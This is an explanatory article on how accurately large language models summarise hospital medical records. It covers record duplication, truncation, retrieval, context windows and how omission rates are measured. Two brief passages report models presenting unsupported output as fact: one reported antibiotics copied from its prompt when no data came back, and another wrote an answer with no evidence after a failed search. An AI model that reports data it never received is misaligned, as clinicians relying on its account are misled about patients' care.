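# How reliably large language models summarise medical records when prompted directly

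## Medical records, their summaries and direct prompting

An electronic health record (EHR), sometimes called an electronic medical record, is a patient's digital file of notes, results, medication lists and orders. Clinicians add to the file at every visit and on every day of a hospital stay, and most of what they add is prose. Hospitals now use large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to write text in reply to an instruction, to condense these files for clinicians. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks that staff at Duke University's hospitals gave to Scout, an LLM tool inside the record system, between September 2025 and August 2026. Requests to summarise or synthesise made up 40.4% of these tasks, more than any other kind, and a request could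 be as short as "summarize this admission".

### What a record contains

The record of a hospital stay starts with an admission note, in which a doctor describes the patient's complaint, history, regular medicines, examination findings and initial plan. Progress notes follow, usually at least one a day. Specialists who give an opinion write consultation notes, surgeons write operation notes, and nurses keep their own notes. The record also contains laboratory results, radiology reports and the medication list. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) observed junior doctors at a London hospital group using nearly all of these documents and results to write discharge summaries. Carenzo and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of record data is free text. A creatinine result has its own database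 field, but the reason a doctor gave for it is probably recorded only in a sentence in one note.

The filing order makes that sentence hard to find. As Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) explain in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, record software keeps a rule from paper charts that each encounter needs a new document and each author writes a separate one. Notes are therefore organised by date and author, and the history of a single medical problem is scattered across dozens of them.

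Medical records vary widely in length. Steinkamp and colleagues counted the words in 104 million notes on 1.96 million patients, written from 2015 to 2020 at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia. The median record had 4,285 words, but the mean was 16,826 because a minority of records were very long. The longest had 6.6 million words. A single admission can also produce a long record. The largest admission in MIMIC-III, a public dataset of intensive care stays used in much of this research, has 1,233 notes, according to *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026).

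### Why records grow long and repetitive

Much of the text in medical records is duplicated. Steinkamp and colleagues counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and found that 50.1% of all words were. This method misses paraphrase, so it probably undercounts duplication. Of the duplicated text, 54.1% came from the same author's earlier writing and the rest from colleagues, although some of the text attributed to colleagues may be shared template wording. Physicians' progress notes and nurses' care plans, which must be comprehensive and up to date every day, were mostly duplicated text, while operation notes and telephone notes, which describe one event, had far less duplication.

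In the Penn data, the duplicated share of text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may be an artefact, since the collection starts in January 2015 and the first notes had few earlier notes to match. But Rule and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, found that outpatient progress notes at another academic centre became 60% longer and 11 percentage points more redundant between 2009 and 2018.

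Two habits account for most of it. Clinicians copy yesterday's note forward and edit it, and they start from templates, blocks of standard wording that may also pull in vital signs or recent results automatically. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, cite an analysis of 23,630 inpatient progress notes in which the author had written only 18% of the text; 46% was copied and 36% came from templates. Their own software deletes template wording and repeated copies. Run on the full records of 1,000 Stanford patients, it removed 47.3% of the characters, on average 220,167 tokens per patient. (A token is the short piece of text in which language models measure length, about three quarters of an English word, so this is something like 165,000 words a patient.)

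Clinicians have reasons to copy old text into new notes. Billing rules and fear of litigation encourage long notes. Steinkamp and colleagues add that some facts stay true for years, and that copying them into today's note is the main way to keep them visible to colleagues who have no time to read the old ones. They warn against simply banning the practice, because the same facts would then be scattered across many short notes. At Penn, telephone notes averaged 42 new words and inpatient admission notes averaged 798.

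Copying from earlier notes puts outdated text under a new date. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (2017) points out that new notes often mix pieces of earlier notes with re-copied data such as the medication list, and that a copied list of symptoms or examination findings may no longer be true. Copying also repeats mistakes, and no one can mark all the copies as wrong.

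Language models may be adding to the repetition in medical records. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted LLM-written summaries among the human notes for 300 MIMIC-III admissions, then had a second model, Gemma-4-26B, write up each stay. Qwen3.8-27B, which had written the inserted summaries, also graded the results. When inserted summaries made up half the record, it rated the write-up's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the record was padded with copied human text of equal length. The effect is modest, about half the variation between two runs on the same record, and the inserted notes were simulated. Still, it suggests that machine-written repetition impairs a later model's write-up more than copied human text does.

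### Who needs a summary

Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) stress in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* that a clinical summary has to suit its reader and purpose. An emergency doctor seeing a new patient wants to know within a minute or two what could kill the patient and which drugs they take. A clinic doctor preparing for a booked visit has a narrower question. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten emergency and primary care physicians on a summary tool from Epic, a large vendor of record software. One reviewer objected that the summary for a colonoscopy patient listed her hay fever, bunions and chicken pox. The tool used the same fixed instruction for every department, which Kahl and colleagues think also caused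 it to leave out some information.

Ward doctors write summaries as well as read them. When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician must write a discharge summary, which typically gives the diagnoses, an account of the stay, medications, allergies, test results and the plan for follow-up. Often one clinician writes it, although a whole team delivered the care and no member saw everything. The hardest part to write is the brief hospital course, the narrative of what happened during the stay. Other sections often come from templates, but this one does not, so researchers often use it to test language models.

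The next clinic or the family doctor may have little besides the summary to go on. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, cite research in which patients without a summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days. This association doesn't show that missing summaries caused the readmissions, because a ward too stretched to write summaries may fall short in other ways too.

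### Direct prompting

The simplest way to get a summary from a language model is direct prompting: giving the model the notes and one instruction in a single call, with no separate step for extraction, retrieval or checking. A typical instruction, composed here for illustration, would be:

> You are a doctor on a hospital ward. Below are all the notes from one patient's stay, oldest first. Write the hospital course for the discharge summary as a single paragraph that a colleague can read in a minute. Use only information from the notes.

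A direct prompt gives the model a short instruction followed by the notes, and the model returns a paragraph. Published prompts are only slightly more elaborate. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) a role, one emergency note, a request for a discharge summary and the sentence "Do not include any additional information not present in the note." Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all the notes of an admission except the discharge summary and asked for a brief hospital course without further explanation. Both prompts name the document wanted but do not list the facts it must contain, so the model has to choose what matters.

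Multi-step systems divide the work among several model calls, such as one to search the record, one to draft the summary and one to check it. Duke's Scout, for example, searches notes, results and medications in several rounds and gives each claim a citation that opens the source.

This kind of search is called retrieval. It finds the relevant passages of the record and gives the model only those. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that works this way. One reason to use retrieval is that a model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one call, a limit called the context window. The Epic tool that Kahl and colleagues tested in 2024 ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and had room for 8,192 tokens for the notes and reply together. That is about 6,000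 words, roughly a third of the mean Penn record. Later models have far larger windows; Kahl and colleagues give 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1.

Most errors in these summaries are omissions or hallucinations. An omission is clinically important information that is in the record but missing from the summary. A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the record does not support. Williams and colleagues found both in the emergency summaries they checked from GPT-4. One summary left out a heart murmur, and another reported follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that the note did not mention. Williams and colleagues use a separate category, inaccuracy, for cases where the note had the right information but the summary misstated it. For example, one summary described a former drinker who had never smoked as a "former smoker". Under the broader definition used here, that is also a hallucination.

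### An invented record and a faulty summary

The following record is invented. It is much shorter than a real one, which would also have many copied passages instead of one.

| Day | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admission note | Chest infection. Creatinine 1.0 mg/dL. |
| 1 | Medication list | Warfarin. |
| 1 | Radiology report | CT with contrast shows the infection. It also shows a 9 mm lung nodule; repeat the scan in three months. |
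| 3 | Progress note | Creatinine 2.1 mg/dL. The team attributes the rise to the contrast. |
| 4 | Progress note | Gut bleed. The team stops warfarin. |
| 5 | Progress note | Medication list, copied forward from day 1: warfarin. |
| 6 | Discharge note | The patient leaves hospital. |

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and its main danger is bleeding. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, so a doubling in two days suggests a kidney injury. Contrast is a dye that makes tissue easier to see on a scan and can sometimes harm the kidneys. Most small lung nodules are harmless, but a few are early cancers, so the radiologist wants to look again.

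Now suppose a model returns this summary, also invented:

> The patient came into hospital with a chest infection and acute kidney injury (creatinine 2.1 mg/dL). CT with contrast on day 1 showed the infection. On day 4 the patient had a gastrointestinal bleed and the team stopped warfarin. The patient left hospital on day 6. Regular medication, including warfarin, continues.

The summary reads well but has three serious faults. It omits the nodule, wrongly gives the kidney injury as a reason for admission, and lists warfarin as both stopped and continued.

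A family doctor who receives only this summary will not order the repeat scan, because nothing in it could alert a reader to the nodule. The sentence about the CT is true and looks complete, since a scan can show an infection and nothing else. Lin and colleagues explain that omissions in general are hard to detect because a checker can look in the record for support for each claim in a summary, but a missing fact leaves no claim to check. Someone has to go through the record, judge each item's salience (how strongly it belongs in the summary), and see whether the summary conveys it.

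The summary mentions the kidney injury, but a reader would have no reason to suspect an error, because serious infections do injure kidneys and patients do arrive with both. The creatinine value it gives is correct, but comes from day 3. Only the day 1 creatinine of 1.0 shows that the injury happened in hospital, and the summary omits it. A doctor who relied on this summary when planning another contrast scan next year would not know that the team blamed the last one for the injury.

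The two sentences about warfarin contradict each other, and an attentive reader can notice this without opening the record. But the reader can't tell from the summary alone which sentence is correct, or whether someone restarted the drug after the bleed. Checking the notes may not settle it quickly either, because both sentences have a source there and the more recent source is the copied list.

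## How much of the record reaches the model

A summary may omit a fact because the model never received it. Hospital software first selects notes by type and date, then cuts the text if it exceeds the model's context window. Some systems also search the remaining text for relevant passages. Even when the model receives a fact, it may not use it if the fact is deep inside a long input.

### Which notes and which dates

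In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write one-sentence summaries for 99 emergency visits. Their software took the patient's most recent earlier admission and gave the model the latest note of each of seven types: discharge summary, admission note, progress note, consultation note, imaging report, ECG and echocardiogram. It excluded older admissions, clinic visits and all but the last progress note, however long the stay.

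In the invented record from the previous section, this rule keeps the day 5 progress note, with its copied medication list, and drops the progress notes from days 3 and 4. This removes the kidney injury, the gut bleed and the decision to stop warfarin, so warfarin looks like a current drug. The CT report of the nodule is kept only because the patient had no later scan. The rule loses less in practice, because all of Golchini's patients had a discharge summary, which would normally mention a bleed.

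GPT-4o then chose among these notes by title, given the patient's complaint, and selected 3.73 on average. Golchini and colleagues report this as 53.2% of the available notes, which is consistent with dividing by seven, but the average patient had only 6.0 of the seven note types, so the share would be about 62%. The model selected admission notes in 97.0% of cases and imaging reports in 81.8%, but progress notes in only 19.2%, although 99% of patients had one. It never selected the ECG for the 23 patients with abdominal pain. That is usually sensible, but an old ECG is useful for comparison when the pain turns out to be a heart attack. The physicians who rated the summaries saw the same packet of up to seven notes, so their ratings cannot reflect the loss of any information left out of that packet.

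In other systems, the user decides how much of the record the model receives. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chat tool inside Stanford's record system, where clinicians choose the data sources and time range before asking a question. This works if they know roughly where the important facts are, but a doctor who doesn't know about a 2022 scan has no reason to extend the range that far back.

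Reading the whole record also costs more. Users of Duke's Scout could choose how far back it searched, and Yeh and colleagues report a median cost of $1.51 a task (mean $3.70) for the whole record against $0.13 (mean $0.49) for the last 30 days. The two groups of tasks are not directly comparable, since users may well pick the longer window for harder questions and sicker patients. Scout also searches in several rounds, so these figures are not the cost of a direct prompt. In May 2026, 31.7% of tasks still used the whole record, but Duke phased out that option between May and July and replaced it with a two-year window. A fact from three years ago now reaches the model only if a newer note repeats it.

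Cost is a weaker reason to use short windows than it was in the spring of 2026. The median Scout task cost $1.35 in February and $0.09 in the 30 days to September 23, partly because the all-time window was no longer used and partly because model prices fell by more than 70%.

### What the token limit cuts

Golchini's packets held no more than seven notes each, and the notes in a packet totalled 5,598 words on average. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 7,500 tokens, which fit easily in GPT-4o's context window. In the Epic tool's 8,192-token window, the average packet would have left about 700 tokens, or some 550 words, for both the instruction and the summary. The standard deviation was 2,314 words, so a packet one standard deviation above the mean comes to about 10,500 tokens. If the lengths follow a bell curve, roughly four packets in ten would exceed the Epic tool's limit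 even without an instruction.

When a record is too long, software usually drops the oldest entries first. One baseline in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) gave the model the whole record in time order, removing the oldest entries until the rest fitted. With Qwen3-4B and a limit of 110,000 tokens, this shortened the record for 179 of 400 questions, and the median loss in those cases was 35.1% of the text. With GPT-5 and a limit of 280,000 tokens, it shortened the record for 21 of the 400.

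An entry's age is a poor guide to its importance. In the invented record, removing the oldest entries first would delete those from day 1, which contain the nodule and the only normal creatinine result. The copied medication list from day 5 would be among the last entries removed.

A model can lose most of its accuracy when records exceed the input it supports. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested several open models on questions about records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. Llama-Poro-2-70B answered 92.6% correctly in the quarter of the data with the shortest records and 6.2% in the quarter with the longest, which exceeded its input limit. Llama-3.1-70B, which has a higher limit, fell only from 96.4% to 93.8%. The quarters also differed in patients and questions, but that can hardly explain why one model fell by 86 points and the other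 by 3.

Some systems split a long record instead of cutting it short. In the London discharge-summary project, some cases exceeded GPT-4's limit of 128,000 tokens. Carenzo and colleagues divided the notes for these cases into five overlapping chunks and had GPT-4 delete repeated information from each without changing the wording. They then joined the chunks and used the result in place of the original notes. This method doesn't drop facts because they are old, but anything GPT-4 wrongly deletes as a repeat will be missing from the notes used to write the summary.

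### Removing templates and copies

If half of a record is duplicated, deleting the duplicates should make room for about twice as much history. TRACE, the Stanford software mentioned in the previous section, compares each finished note with the templates and earlier notes that went into it, which Epic's system records. It then looks for long recurring passages and treats any that appear in more than five patients' notes as template wording. TRACE deletes all template wording but keeps the first instance of copied text.

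To check whether TRACE removed facts, Cahoon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract information from notes with and without it, covering 13 items for 276 liver transplant patients and seven for 100 deliveries. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false findings, rose by 0.004 for the transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for the deliveries with TRACE. Two physicians reviewed samples of the text marked for deletion and judged between 0.3% and 6.6% of it to be the clinician's own writing.

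With one query per patient encounter, Stanford would save about $1.00 million over three years at Gemini 3.8 Flash's list price and $13.58 million at GPT-6 Astra's. This assumes that every query reads the patient's entire record. Duke's decision to drop its all-time window suggests that hospitals may not allow this, which would make the savings smaller.

Keeping only the first copy can remove current information as well as outdated information. In the invented record, TRACE could remove the day 5 medication list as a copy and leave the decision to stop warfarin as the last mention of the drug. If the team had restarted warfarin on day 7 and pasted in the original order, TRACE could remove that too, and the model would read that the patient no longer takes it. Cahoon and colleagues warn that the software may delete important repeated findings, for instance in physical examinations. In their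 prediction tests, models trained on the shortened notes were more likely to identify patients who would return to hospital within 30 days, but less likely to identify women who would bleed heavily after birth. They did not test summaries, where a repeated finding may be the only sign that a problem persists.

### What retrieval returns

Retrieval avoids the token limit, but the search can miss facts. The main test of retrieval on recent models is BRIE, which the same Stanford group introduced in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026). It has 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, drawn from the records of 68 patients with a median of 400 notes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and reference answers, and physicians checked them. The score is fact recall, the share of the reference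 answer's facts that the model's answer conveys.

One set-up filled each model's context window with the most recent notes. Another, dense retrieval, cut the notes into 4,000-character chunks, represented the meaning of each chunk and of the question as a list of numbers, and gave the model the 50 chunks closest to the question. Across models, dense retrieval matched or beat the full window on fact recall with 69% fewer tokens. It helped weak models most, adding 0.18 to the recall of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 used dense retrieval to find a 2019 lung function test showing severe obstruction, which it had missed when it read the recent notes in full.

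With retrieval, recall was 0.13 lower for questions whose answers had to combine several encounters than for questions with a single source. The drop was about the same with the full window (0.12) and larger (0.20) with an agent that searched by keyword, read notes and searched again, although Cahoon and colleagues tried the agent only with two Claude models.

Retrieval probably works less well for summaries than it did in these tests. Every BRIE question names what to look for, such as a biopsy or a urinary infection, and the search can match those words. A prompt like "Summarise this admission" gives the search no specific finding to match. If the patient had a chest infection, a search for the hospital course will rank passages about the infection highly and may miss a single sentence about a nodule.

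When a search returns nothing, the model may report data it never received. In *EHR-MCP* (2025), a GPT-4-family model fetched hospital data through software tools. In one case antibiotic data were unavailable, and the model reported ceftriaxone and vancomycin, which were examples in its prompt. Yeh and colleagues describe a rare fault at Duke, found in testing in May 2026, in which a search failed partway and Scout wrote its answer without any evidence. Duke now checks that there is evidence immediately before Scout writes, but this check can't detect a search that missed only some of the relevant notes.

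### Direct input, retrieval and step-by-step prompting compared

Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*, tested summaries instead of questions. They used five open models: Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B, with context windows of about 4,000 tokens; Llama 3 8B, with 8,000; and Qwen2.5-7B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with 128,000. All are small by current standards. They could not use closed models because of the data licences.

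The first task was to write a discharge summary for MIMIC-III patients who stayed in hospital for more than three days. The second was to write the assessment and plan of a daily progress note, given no earlier notes, the previous day's note or all earlier notes. For each task, the models received either the input directly or passages selected by retrieval. In a third arm, the prompt told the model to list the important events in order before writing. The table gives ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much wording the model's text shares, in the same order, with the clinician's.

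| Model | Discharge summary, direct | Discharge summary, retrieval | Plan with previous day's note, direct | Plan with previous day's note, retrieval | Plan with all earlier notes, direct | Plan with all earlier notes, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 15.0 | 26.1 | 29.5 | 23.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.3 | 17.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.8 | 15.9 | 33.2 | 22.1 | 32.4 | 21.4 |
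| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 25.4 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 13.5 | – | – | – | – | – |

Retrieval helped three of the four models that used it on discharge summaries and two of three on daily plans, where Llama 3 did much worse with it. Listing events first did not help. With this method, Mistral's score for the hospital course fell from 12.3 to 10.0, and no model beat its own best score from direct prompting on the daily plans.

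Adding the previous day's note raised every model's score, by 5.6 points for Qwen and 16.6 for Llama 3 with direct input. Some of that gain probably comes from copying, since clinicians carry much of one day's plan into the next. Adding all the earlier notes raised Qwen's score by another 0.9 points and slightly lowered the other two models' scores. Mistral could not have processed them all, because this input averaged 6,875 tokens.

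A third task used EHRShot, a Stanford dataset of structured records, to predict whether a patient would receive one of six diagnoses within a year. Qwen, reading the records directly, found none of the true lupus cases, but its accuracy was still 95.1% because 95.6% of the patients did not have lupus. Retrieval found none either. Across all the tasks, Qwen's scores rose slightly with input length, Llama 3's stayed flat, and those of the two models with the smallest context windows fell. Kruse and colleagues conclude that long context windows help models take in the input but do not consistently improve clinical reasoning.

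An emergency physician also reviewed ten pairs of Qwen's discharge summaries. Those written with retrieval had slightly fewer hallucinations, but both kinds emphasised less relevant diagnoses and included some that the team had already ruled out.

The conclusion about long windows rests on short inputs, the longest of which averaged nearly 10,000 tokens, less than a tenth of Qwen's window. For the discharge summaries, the models received only records from the last 24 or 48 hours of the stay (500 or 1,940 tokens on average), while the clinician's summary covered the whole stay. No model could have reported a scan from day 1 of a five-day stay unless a later note mentioned it, so the low scores are partly due to what Kruse and colleagues left out of the input.

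### Will larger windows end omissions?

The Finnish records and the comparison of GPT-5 with Qwen3-4B show that larger context windows reduce the losses from truncation. If truncation were the main cause of omissions, a model that could hold the whole record would make few of them.

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 real pregnancies. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the relevant evidence and once with the full history up to the decision. The histories averaged 30,800 tokens, well within every model's context window. All 17 models did worse with the full history, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points. Gemini-3-Flash, the best of them, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. These are small or low-cost models, and the strongest models of 2026 might lose less.

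Fourteen of the 17 models did worse with only the same day's records than with the full history, so shortening the input in this way was no solution. The three exceptions were all medical models. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to context windows shorter than 256,000 tokens, but two general models with 131,000-token windows did better with the full history.

Where a fact sits in the input may also affect accuracy. Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, sorted the answers of six older models, including versions of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window, by where the evidence lay in the patient's timeline. Accuracy was 59.5% in the best tenth of the timeline and 37.6% in the worst. Basu calls this a clinical case of "lost in the middle", models' tendency to overlook facts halfway through a long text, but the data fit that description poorly. The worst tenth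 lay 70 to 80% of the way through, and accuracy across the middle of the record was only 2.0 points below that at the edges. The records averaged about 78,000 tokens, more than these models could hold, so truncation may explain some of the misses.

Longer text doesn't always make models less accurate. *MedicalBench* (2026) found practically no correlation (0.02) between the length of a note and how accurately models extracted medical concepts from it. But in *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), 23 of 24 models became less accurate as the number of discharge summaries per patient rose from one to five, with an average loss of 8.9 points on the content of answers. Together with the lower scores in BRIE on questions that span several encounters, this suggests that models struggle more with combining separate episodes than with the number of words.

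BRIE allows a direct test of window size, because the same models answered both with their full windows and with only the latest 180,000 tokens. For the 63 questions with evidence further back than that, recall was 0.25 lower than for the rest under the 180,000-token limit, and 0.16 lower with full windows. Some records were longer than any window tested, with evidence up to 7.2 million tokens back.

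The best recall with full windows was 0.78, from Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can read a million tokens, reached 0.73. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, because a question can have several good answers. When Cahoon and colleagues scored each response against the valid answer it matched best, recall on a sample of questions rose by an average of 0.12. BRIE also counts every fact equally, whatever its clinical importance, and has no scores for later models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

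One of its cases rules out truncation as the cause of the omissions. When asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported episodes from December 2020 and May 2022 but left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis was normal. The software had filled the context window from the newest note backwards, so if the 2020 episode was in the input, the notes from the summer of 2022 were too.

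## What summaries leave out, and how often

A summary has to leave out most of the record, so a missing fact counts as an omission only if it belonged in the summary. Anyone counting omissions must therefore judge whether each fact in the record is important enough to include and whether the summary covers it.

### Salience and coverage

Lin and colleagues put this definition in a form that software can use. They split the record into sentences and define a sentence's salience as the probability that a clinician would include its content in the summary, given everything else in the record. A sentence's coverage is 0 if the summary lacks its content, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly and 2 if the summary states it directly. An omission is a sentence with high salience and a coverage of 0.

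By this definition, leaving out the nodule in the invented record is an omission, but leaving out normal hearing would not be, even if the admission note had recorded it. The colonoscopy patient's summary has the opposite fault because it includes hay fever, which was not salient.

Coverage is hard to judge. Suppose the summary had mentioned the 9 mm nodule but not the repeat scan. On this scale the radiologist's sentence would probably score 1, because it supports a statement in the summary and adds timing that the summary lacks. A score of 1 does not count as an omission, even though the three-month deadline is what the family doctor most needs to know. Two internal medicine clinicians used the scale to compare 300 sentences from hospital notes with hospital courses written by doctors. They disagreed on 57 sentences, and 33 of those disagreements were between 0, which counts as an omission,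 and 1, which does not.

A fact can also be missing from one part of a document but present in another. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, deleted single facts from clinical notes to build test notes with known omissions, and found that 32.0% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If a discharge summary mentions a stopped drug in the narrative but not under medication changes, reviewers can reasonably differ on whether that is an omission.

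Which details matter depends on the reader. If the invented patient came back two weeks later with black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut, the emergency doctor would need to know about the earlier bleed and the warfarin, but the nodule would hardly matter that night. The family doctor would need the nodule, the date of the next scan and a reminder to recheck the kidneys. A summary without the nodule would serve the emergency doctor well but could cause serious harm if the family doctor relied on it. In the Epic trial, one reviewer objected that a summary left out premenstrual dysphoric disorder, for which the patient had had medication changes. Her family doctor would want to know that, but a doctor setting her broken wrist probably would not need to.

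Clinicians also disagree when they judge the same summary for the same purpose. Deschepper (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, asked 31 clinicians, including 13 general practitioners and 16 hospital specialists, to judge the same 30 summaries. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had written the summaries from Dutch discharge letters using one detailed prompt. The clinicians answered 33 questions about the content of each summary. They marked information as missing in 15.6% of answers, or about five items per summary, and as hallucinated in 3.1%. They agreed poorly on what was missing, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.198, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

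Some of that disagreement arose because the clinicians understood instructions in the prompt, such as "show temporary medication", in different ways. The overall marks from general practitioners and specialists did not differ significantly, but an overall mark can't show which facts each group wanted.

### What reviewers found missing

Williams and colleagues prompted GPT-4 directly to summarise 100 randomly chosen visits by adults who went home from an emergency department in San Francisco. The model received one note per visit, typically about 800 words long, and wrote summaries with a median length of 235 words. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against the note in ten areas, from the presenting complaint to the plan.

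Williams and colleagues found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. Only 33% had no error of any kind. On the same notes, the older GPT-3.5-turbo had omissions in 50% of its summaries, hallucinations in 64% and inaccuracies in 36%. GPT-4 made far fewer false statements but left out relevant information almost as often, although its summaries were a third shorter.

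GPT-4 most often omitted details from the physical examination (20% of summaries) and the history of the complaint (10%). Its hallucinations were mostly in the plan or among other events of the visit. The reviewers' comments list 64 omissions, about 1.4 per affected summary. Thirteen were abnormal examination findings, such as a cut or red eyes, and eight were imaging results. Others included a known blood clot in the lung, the use of oestrogen and a report staff had filed about a suspicious injury.

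The hallucination figure is probably too high for ordinary use. Fifteen of the 48 hallucinations in the comments were words the model had put in place of text the hospital had redacted to protect patients' identities. Others were standard advice about follow-up or when to return, which often suited the patient but did not appear in the note. When Williams and colleagues excluded both kinds, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. Omissions therefore outnumber the hallucinations that matter by a wider margin than in the headline figures.

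Kahl and colleagues found a much wider gap with Epic's GPT-4 tool, which used a single fixed prompt. In August and September 2024, ten physicians in San Diego, six from emergency medicine and four from primary care, tried it on recent records. They rated 208 summaries and commented on 147. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and counted 46 reports of missing information, 27 complaints about token limits, 20 reports of confusing content, five reports of hallucinated or wrong information, and 71 positive comments.

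The 31% obtained by dividing 46 by 147 is not an omission rate, because Kahl and colleagues encouraged comments but did not have the physicians check every summary line by line against the notes. A physician who had not read the notes could not know what was missing, and one comment could mention several faults. Physicians reported missing information about nine times as often as hallucination. This ratio is more useful, though it depends on which faults they happened to notice.

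Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported much lower rates. They all worked for Tortus AI, which has a product that writes notes from consultations. They used transcripts of mock consultations, averaging 110 sentences, rather than medical records. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, nearly all with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Most of the experiments varied the wording of a direct prompt, some added further steps, and one used notes written by clinicians. Two doctors checked each of the 450 notes against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

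The doctors marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omitted and 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinated. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and 286 omissions (16.7%) and 84 hallucinations (44%) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. That may be true of a single error, but the 450 notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

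The 3.45% omission rate is an average over prompts of very different quality. In one series of prompts, the first produced 61 major omissions in 25 notes and the last produced none. Asgari and colleagues revised the prompts on the same consultations they used for scoring, so the last prompt might do worse on new ones.

### Why published rates run from 3% to 47%

Most of the difference between Asgari's 3.45% and Williams's 47% comes from the denominator. Suppose a model summarises 100 records with 30 important facts each, leaving out one fact from each of 50 summaries and none from the other 50. Half the summaries have an omission, but only 50 of the 3,000 important facts, or 1.7%, are missing. The table adds two other denominators in use. It assumes ten hallucinations across the 100 summaries and 580 sentences per record, the average for the hospital stays that Lin and colleagues studied.

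| Denominator | Calculation | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Important facts | 50 of 3,000 | 1.7% |
| All sentences in the records | 50 of 58,000 | 0.09% |
| All errors | 50 of 60 | 83% |

These rates also change differently when a model gets worse. If the model left out five facts from each of the same 50 summaries, the share of facts omitted would rise to 8.3%, while the share of summaries with an omission would stay at 50%.

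To calculate omission rates, Williams and colleagues divided by the number of summaries, while Asgari and colleagues divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts, including greetings and small talk that no one would put in a note. Asgari's 286 major omissions come to 0.64 per note. If these had fallen at random across the notes, 1 − e^(−0.64), or 47%, of notes would have had at least one, the same as Williams's figure. The match is a coincidence, and the true share was probably lower because some prompts produced far more major omissions than others. But the summaries in the two studies could be of similar quality.

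Asgari's omission rate (3.45%) and hallucination rate (1.47%) can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of the transcript and the second is a share of the much shorter notes. There were nine omissions for every hallucination, although the omission rate was only a little over twice the hallucination rate. Published hallucination rates vary even more widely than omission rates, from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries.

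Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) published counts in *CARE* that can be used to calculate omission rates on real data. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from December 2024, wrote the summaries, and two clinicians labelled each source sentence as important or not and as covered by the summary or not. In 15 consultations, the first clinician marked 185 of 826 sentences as important and found 27 of them missing. The missing sentences made up 3.3% of all sentences but 14.6% of the important ones. In 16 hospital stays, the same clinician marked 591 of 1,808 sentences as important and found 264 of them missing, which is 14.6% of all sentences and 44.7% of the important ones.

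The second clinician reached similar totals but did not always choose the same sentences. Of the 27 omissions that the first clinician found in the consultations, the second agreed on 21 and added 10 others.

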